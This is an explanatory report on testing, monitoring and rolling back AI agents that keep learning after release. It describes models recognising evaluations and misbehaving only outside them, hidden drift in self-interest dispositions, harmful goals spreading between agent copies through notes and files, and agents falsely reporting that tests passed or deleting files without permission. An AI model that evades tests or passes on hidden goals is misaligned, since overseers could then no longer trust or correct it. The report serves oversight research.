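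For an agent that keeps learning, the biggest gap is that the replay stops after one reply. It can show that a new version flatters somebody, but not what that person says next or how a month of flattery affects them. The replay also leaves out business customers and people who haven't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Outside auditors can use a less accurate version of this test that relies on public data. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

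### When a model recognises the test

A test is poor evidence of how a model will behave after release if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from six groups of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The cues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file named solution.py.

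A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. But in tests for scheming, the model's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. In tests for reward hacking, the model considered how someone would check or score the work in 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. Such thoughts also affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in replayed conversations.

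The bound on rare failures is unreliable if the agent can recognise tests. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of 3,000 test tasks, only 30 can reveal the misbehaviour, and there is a 74% chance that none of them will. The developer would then report a failure rate below 0.1% when the true rate is 1%. With 3,000 replayed conversations, of which the agent recognises about 5%, the developer could expect to see about 28 failures.

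Learning after release could widen the gap between how a model behaves in tests and in real use, even if the model has no intention to deceive. Users give feedback only during real use, so their feedback directly rewards or punishes only what the model does there. An assistant might learn to skip confirmations in ordinary projects but keep asking for them in anything that looks like a test. The developer should therefore build safety tests by replaying real sessions where possible, and compare results on replayed and conventional tasks after each update. If the conventional score stays at 99% while the replayed score falls, the conventional test no longer measures how the model behaves for users.

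### Experts, then a few users

Expert testers can notice problems that nobody has defined, as OpenAI's did when the GPT-4o update seemed slightly off to them. But they see too few conversations to find rare faults. An expert who has 200 conversations with a model has only an 18% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000. Testers' concerns should therefore count even without statistics to support them. One workable rule is that an expert's written objection stops the release until someone has investigated it and answered in writing.

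The experts also need some independence from the team that wants to release the update. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessments are too slow for every checkpoint, but they could be used on the fixed reference version and the gate.

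The developer then tests the update in a small release, with live tools and real users' reactions. It should assign users at random, because volunteers tend to be more forgiving and more skilled. It should also write down beforehand which results would stop the release, using measures that were not part of the reward. The model has to stay frozen during the trial so that the version that passes is the one people tried.

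Even a trial without injuries provides limited evidence about accidents. The Tern's manufacturer plans to try each update in 50 homes for two weeks, for a total of 700 days of use. If nobody gets hurt, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the injury rate is below 0.43% per home per day. Across 3,000 homes, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 13 injuries a day. The trial can show that an update is clumsy or annoying, but the evidence that it won't injure people has to come mostly from the fixed limits on force and speed and from laboratory tests.

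Only full release is large enough to reveal the rarest faults, and by then every user is exposed to them. In a product that handles 400 million requests a day, as Tab does, a fault that occurs once in ten million replies would go undetected in every earlier step and then appear about 40 times a day.

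## Monitoring taught behaviour and undoing it

Since some faults appear only after full release, the developer should decide beforehand which measurements will raise an alarm and what happens when they do.

### Alarms and actions

Suppose a coding assistant has 200,000 users. The company updates the shared weights once a week, and each user's copy also keeps its own notes. An automatic grader checks a random sample of 2,000 replies a day, and people check some of its grades. The company might set alarms like these, though the right numbers would depend on the product.

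| What to watch | Alarm level | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults, such as claiming that tests passed when they failed | The rate rises from 0.4% to 0.9% over at least 4,000 graded replies | Pause learning and give the current and reference versions the same requests |
| Violations, such as deleting files without permission | One confirmed case | Remove the access that made it possible and pause learning |
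| Refusals of harmful requests | The assistant refuses fewer than 980 of 1,000 fixed malware requests, when the reference version refused 990 | Roll back |
| Refusals of ordinary requests | The rate doubles | Read the refused requests and check the reward |
| Differences between user groups | One group's fault rate is twice the average | Read that group's conversations and pause learning if the fault is real |
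| What one user has taught their copy | A note concerns a behaviour closed to feedback, or more than 5% of 200 fixed requests get a different outcome than they would without the notes | Suspend the notes responsible and ask the user about them |

One violation is enough because waiting for a reliable rate of deleted projects would mean waiting for more deleted projects. Small changes in common faults need much more evidence. To distinguish a rate p₁ from a rate p₂, the developer needs about

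$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

replies from each version. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With rates of 0.4% and 0.9%, n is about 4,000. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives the same figure and adds that it assumes independent replies. In Kaplan's data, asking the same question in several wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the requirement to 12,000.

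At 2,000 replies a day, grading 4,000 takes two days. A product updated every five hours would go through about ten versions in that time, so its developer would have to combine graded replies from several versions to detect the change.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If the company tests 20 behaviours every day at the 5% level, it will flag about one change a day that isn't real, and its engineers will soon stop looking at the alarms. At the 0.1% level, it would flag about seven a year, but each comparison would need about 8,800 replies per version.

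Small groups need separate samples. A group with 2% of the users accounts for only 40 of the 2,000 replies graded each day, so collecting 4,000 would take 100 days. The company can instead grade 400 replies a day from that group and reach 4,000 in ten days.

For individual copies, the developer can adapt a simple statistic from *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely. It measures how often two consecutive versions of a system treat the same request differently:

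$$D = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here g is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. Comparing a user's copy with a copy that has no notes shows how much the notes have changed these outcomes, without anyone reading the user's conversations. But in this statistic, an answer with insecure code is the same outcome as one with secure code, so the developer also needs to grade some of the answers.

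These tests should run on a temporary copy that can't learn from them. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that a model may adapt to evaluations it sees repeatedly, especially if they become part of its feedback.

### Measuring drift in dispositions

A model's dispositions are its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Kaplan's test has 30 questions about self-interest, for example whether the model would take more access than its task needs, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each of these questions comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 plainly harmful requests. A separate language model classifies the answers.

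Kaplan began with a null test, which compares a model with itself, so any difference is noise. Each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier would.

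Kaplan then deliberately caused drift in Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers. Kaplan trained each copy on 6,000 medical questions, with a different share of subtly harmful answers. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each copy's share of acceptable answers on self-interest and that of a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
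|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A copy of the model whose training data was three-quarters harmful looked normal with reasoning on, but gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of this drift. A company that monitors only the default setting could therefore miss drift that appears when it shortens the reasoning to save money.

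A single overall score can hide drift too. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, acceptable answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points, but the change in the overall score was within the noise.

Reading the model's internal activations avoided the problem with reasoning, because these readings changed steadily with the share of harmful training data. But they also respond to harmless training. Training on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as adding harmful content then did. An alarm based on these readings is therefore a reason to run more tests, but a poor reason to roll back the model.

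The method is too coarse to catch rare faults. The smallest change it could detect was about 3 to 11 points in self-interest and oversight, and 11 to 23 points in refusals of harmful requests, depending on the model. Kaplan tested only two small models, which learned from prepared examples rather than live feedback. The questions were also easy to recognise as tests. Within these limits, the method suits a weekly check of broad tendencies, alongside grading real replies.

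### Forecasting where learning leads

All these measurements detect changes that have already happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose trajectory-centred evaluation, which would also study where a learning system could end up. They consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system after every update when it learns separately for each user.

Before release, evaluators would put the system in a sandbox and let it learn over many simulated sessions. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to its output, or let the system choose its own tasks. They would pause learning at regular intervals to test what the system can do and tends to do. Repeating this with friendly and hostile users would let them estimate how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour and how much effort an attacker needs to cause it.

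The sandbox records would then serve as training data for a monitor used after release. Each example would contain a state of the system, the interactions that followed, and the behaviour that evaluators later measured. The monitor would learn to predict behaviour from the state and interactions, for instance the chance that a copy will stop refusing malware requests within ten sessions. It should also report the uncertainty of its predictions, because growing uncertainty is itself a reason to intervene.

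Forecasts may fail if learning is very sensitive to small differences, as the weather is. If two copies differ by 0.1% on some measure and the gap doubles every session, it will exceed 50% after nine sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three or four sessions.

Learning may also settle into several different stable states, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call attractors. For example, an assistant might end up asking most users to confirm every deletion but never asking a few. If one history in 1,000 leads to the bad state, 500 sandbox runs have a 61% chance of never reaching it, but about 200 copies would reach it among 200,000 users. An attacker could also search for such histories. In both cases, one example is enough to prove that the problem exists, while clean runs can't rule it out, however many there are.

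Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest four ways to design systems that are easier to forecast:

- Contractive update rules make differences between copies shrink over time. This has a cost, because if each update keeps 90% of an earlier difference, only 12% of a useful correction is left after 20 updates.
- The system's own learning goals can favour stability. Rewarding curiosity makes a system harder to predict, while rewarding it for avoiding surprises steadies it but may trap it in a bad state.
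- Gated adaptation stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable.
- Circuit-breakers pause learning or roll it back when a monitor can no longer predict the system, or when the system approaches a state that nobody has studied.

Pacchiardi and colleagues' proposal includes no experiments. They haven't built the sandbox or tested a monitor on a system that changes its weights. Nobody knows how common either obstacle is in real products. They cite one related success, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a single conversation. The circuit-breaker looks like the most practical part to adopt now, since a developer can trigger it with ordinary alarms until forecasts exist.

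### Testing one memory at a time

When an agent learns through notes, the developer can test each note directly by removing it. Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, did this with four existing memory systems. They froze the agent's notes partway through a series of tasks, split them into single claims, and had the agent do later tasks with all the claims and with one missing. Each comparison ran five times. If d̄ is the average change in score from keeping the claim and s is the standard deviation of the five changes, the 95% confidence interval is

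$$\bar d \pm 2.78\, \frac{s}{\sqrt 5}$$

A claim counted as harmful if the whole interval for the average change in score was below zero. Suppose keeping a note changes the score by −0.04, −0.06, −0.05, −0.02 and −0.08. The average is −0.05 and the interval runs from about −0.08 to −0.02, so the note counts as harmful.

By this measure, 12% to 33% of the claims worsened later work. Some had become outdated, and others relied on information that the agent no longer had. Huang and Ma reduced the share to between 4% and 6% by admitting notes more carefully. A claim was added immediately if the agent's environment directly confirmed it, but a generalisation was added only once supporting cases outnumbered opposing ones by three.

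The test measures task performance, so a note that tells the agent to skip confirmations might count as helpful. A safety audit should instead count violations with and without each note. The test also misses bad advice that appears in two notes, because removing either note alone changes nothing. The developer should remove similar notes together.

Testing 100 notes on ten tasks, five times each, takes 5,000 runs, which is too slow to do while a user waits. *DriftGuard* (2026) instead uses paired runs done in advance to train a fast model, which estimates whether a memory will cause drift before the agent acts on that memory. The paper warns that disabling the flagged memories may not protect an agent against new kinds of attack.

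Auditors also need to trace a harmful note to its source. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents often drop dates and source links when they summarise their logs into general rules. If those links are missing, deleting the original conversation leaves the rule in place. Each note should therefore record the date, the account, the agent's version and the conversations behind it, and a summary should keep all of these.

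### What users report

Users sometimes notice changes that no monitor covers. In March 2023, developers using GPT-4 found that it followed instructions differently and that its coding style had changed. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), posts on developer forums revealed the change about a week after it began, and no monitoring alert had fired.

A company can catch some of these changes by asking its product the same questions every day. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this with several chatbots from outside the companies that make them. In September 2026, comments from the French company Mistral's chatbot nearly tripled in average length, and its judgements became more cautious. Users had seen little change in the interface beyond a renamed option.

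A complaint may be useful even when it is about the wrong fault. After GPT-5.1 launched, users told OpenAI that the model was oddly overfamiliar. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company then checked for verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The cause was the reward for the "Nerdy" personality, but this became clear only months later, when engineers compared personality settings. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common there as elsewhere.

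Many reports contain too little information to act on. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which tried to reproduce reported failures of AI agents, found that reports seldom gave the model version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. Users can't be expected to know most of this, so the report button should attach it automatically and let them remove anything private.

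The developer should also divide the number of reports by the amount of use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that raw counts can't distinguish a more harmful system from a more widely used one. If reports rise from 30 to 60 while tasks rise from one million to three million, the rate falls from 30 to 20 per million tasks. The developer should investigate any serious report, whatever the rate.

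### Spread between copies

Monitoring copies of an AI separately assumes that faults don't spread between them, but Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that they may. An AI that behaves well in tests might, in rare circumstances, adopt a harmful goal during use, perhaps while working on an unusually ambitious task. It could then pass the goal on through shared code, memory files, altered prompts or text on the internet. The post's example is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X.

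The argument is that spreading this way may be easier than deceiving evaluators. A deceptive model has to hide its goal throughout training and testing, but those tests can't detect a goal that first appears after release. An agent with a long-term goal also has a reason to recruit other copies to work on it.

There is still little evidence that AIs would do this on their own. Redwood Research considered consistent, adversarial misalignment of this kind quite unlikely for the models of the time, because they were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning. It doubts that an absence of observed cases will remain reassuring as models improve, partly because an AI with no good opportunity to spread its goal might not try.

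*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay et al., 2026) tested whether notes could carry such a goal. The researchers used prompts to give one agent a harmful goal that it couldn't carry out in its own session, then let a second agent with an ordinary prompt read its notes. In 71% of runs, the first agent recorded the goal and the second acted on it. When another model checked the notes before the agent stored them, the figure fell to 34%. When the researchers removed the memory tool, it fell to 11% rather than to zero, because agents wrote the goal in ordinary files instead. Some goals survived 100 sessions of unrelated work.

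The researchers supplied the harmful goals, so these figures don't measure how often such goals arise, but they show that clearing an agent's official memory may not stop the spread. After an alarm, the developer should also search shared files and check whether the fault is more common among copies that work on the same project. If copies learn through shared weights, the developer should pause them immediately, because the next update could give one copy's habit to all of them.

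### Rolling back

Undoing a taught behaviour takes five steps: pausing learning, rolling back, removing the data responsible, retraining, and confirming that the behaviour has gone. Pausing comes first because a faulty agent otherwise keeps producing data for its own next update. The pause should cover automatic notes as well as weight updates, and the developer should keep the logs.

A rollback has to restore an agent's whole configuration. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, describes this as the agent's model, prompts, memory and tools, the logic that coordinates them, and the rules that govern the agent. If the developer restores last month's weights but leaves this month's notes in memory, the agent may repeat the fault on its next task, so each release needs a matching snapshot of the whole configuration. Lonkar also points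 out that even a complete rollback can't unsend an email or bring back a customer's deleted files. Somebody has to repair those effects separately.

Rolling back also discards good learning. In the earlier example of a fault that takes two weeks to notice, it would remove 67 updates and everything the assistant learned from them about new software libraries. Users may have to correct the same mistakes again. When people rely on a chatbot's character, the change itself can upset them. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) observes that users recognise a companion partly by its behaviour, and counts OpenAI's rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update as a disruption of this kind.

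Whether rollback is worth these losses depends on how serious the harm is. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, compared policies for maintaining ordinary prediction models on 13 data streams. When retraining required very few resources, removing the trial stage for new models, and with it the option of rollback, improved the overall result on 11 of the streams. But their main measure counted every wrong prediction equally, and a company whose assistant has started deleting projects can't expect many correct answers to make up for that harm.

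### Removing what the agent learned

Engineers can find the update that caused a fault by testing the middle one of the 67 versions, then the middle of whichever half contains the fault's first appearance, and so on. This takes at most seven tests if the fault appeared suddenly and stayed. If it grew a little with each update, no single update caused it, and the engineers should look for a faulty reward.

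They then remove the feedback that taught the behaviour, but this can leave contaminated data behind, because every conversation since the fault began came from a version that had it. If the assistant had started leaving out security checks, honest praise for its fast new code would teach the next version to leave them out too. OpenAI had a similar problem with the goblins. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training on data with many goblins in it, and it mentioned them even more often than its predecessor.

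Retraining should start from the last good checkpoint, because training the faulty version to stop a behaviour can suppress it only in the situations engineers test. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues with a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then become misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when acting as an agent.

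Training on clean data can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. The final check should therefore cover old safety behaviour as well as the fault, in chat and in agent tasks, with reasoning on and off. It also needs as many trials as were used to detect the fault. If it took 4,000 replies to detect a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, 200 replies can't show that the rate has fallen again.

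If each user has a separate set of weights, the developer has to repeat all of this for every copy. If retraining one copy takes ten minutes, retraining 200,000 copies on 100 machines running around the clock would take about two weeks. Running 3,000 safety tests on each copy would add 600 million tests. Returning every copy to the shared version is faster, but then all users lose what they taught, including those whose copies were fine. If what users teach is stored as personal notes instead, the developer can delete only the harmful notes.

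### A response plan

For the coding assistant in the example, a plan for serious faults could look like this. The times run from the alarm.

| Deadline | Step | When it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Pause all learning, including automatic notes, and preserve the logs. | No weights or notes are changing. |
| 1 hour | Remove the access or switch off the feature that allows the harm. Try to reproduce the fault. | The assistant can no longer cause this harm. |
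| 4 hours | Restore the last version that passed the full tests, with its matching prompts, tools and notes. | The request that raised the alarm gets a normal result. |
| 1 day | List the files, messages and accounts affected. Tell the users and begin repairs. | Every affected user knows what happened. |
| 1 week | Find the cause. Remove the harmful feedback, the notes based on it and the outputs that repeat the fault. | A trial copy trained without them doesn't show the fault. |
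| 3 weeks | Retrain from the last good checkpoint and run the full release tests. | The new version matches the reference on every closed behaviour. |
| 5 weeks | Give the new version to a small random group for two weeks, then to everyone. | The fault rate is back to its old level in a large enough sample. |
| 9 weeks | Repeat the tests after a month of full use. | The fault hasn't returned. |

The person on duty needs the authority to take the first three steps without a meeting, because users may lose work during a delay, whereas a false alarm loses only a few hours of learning. If the last good version has a serious fault, such as a known security hole, it may be safer to switch the feature off until a repaired version is ready.

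Learning should resume once the cause of a rollback is gone, rather than after a fixed waiting period. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, Sadeghian and colleagues' system blocks retraining until the data are clean or a long time limit expires. After one caused by poor performance, it can retrain early in an emergency. Similarly, an agent that learns from people should not resume learning after an attack until the developer has excluded the hostile accounts, or after reward hacking until the reward has changed.

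The response needs to start faster for a home robot. If a Tern injures somebody, it should stop at once, and within 15 minutes the manufacturer should switch every robot with the same version to reminders only. Some of the 3,000 robots will be offline, so each one should also switch itself to reminders only if it hasn't reached the manufacturer for a day, even though some users will then lose help such as having their tea fetched because their router is broken.
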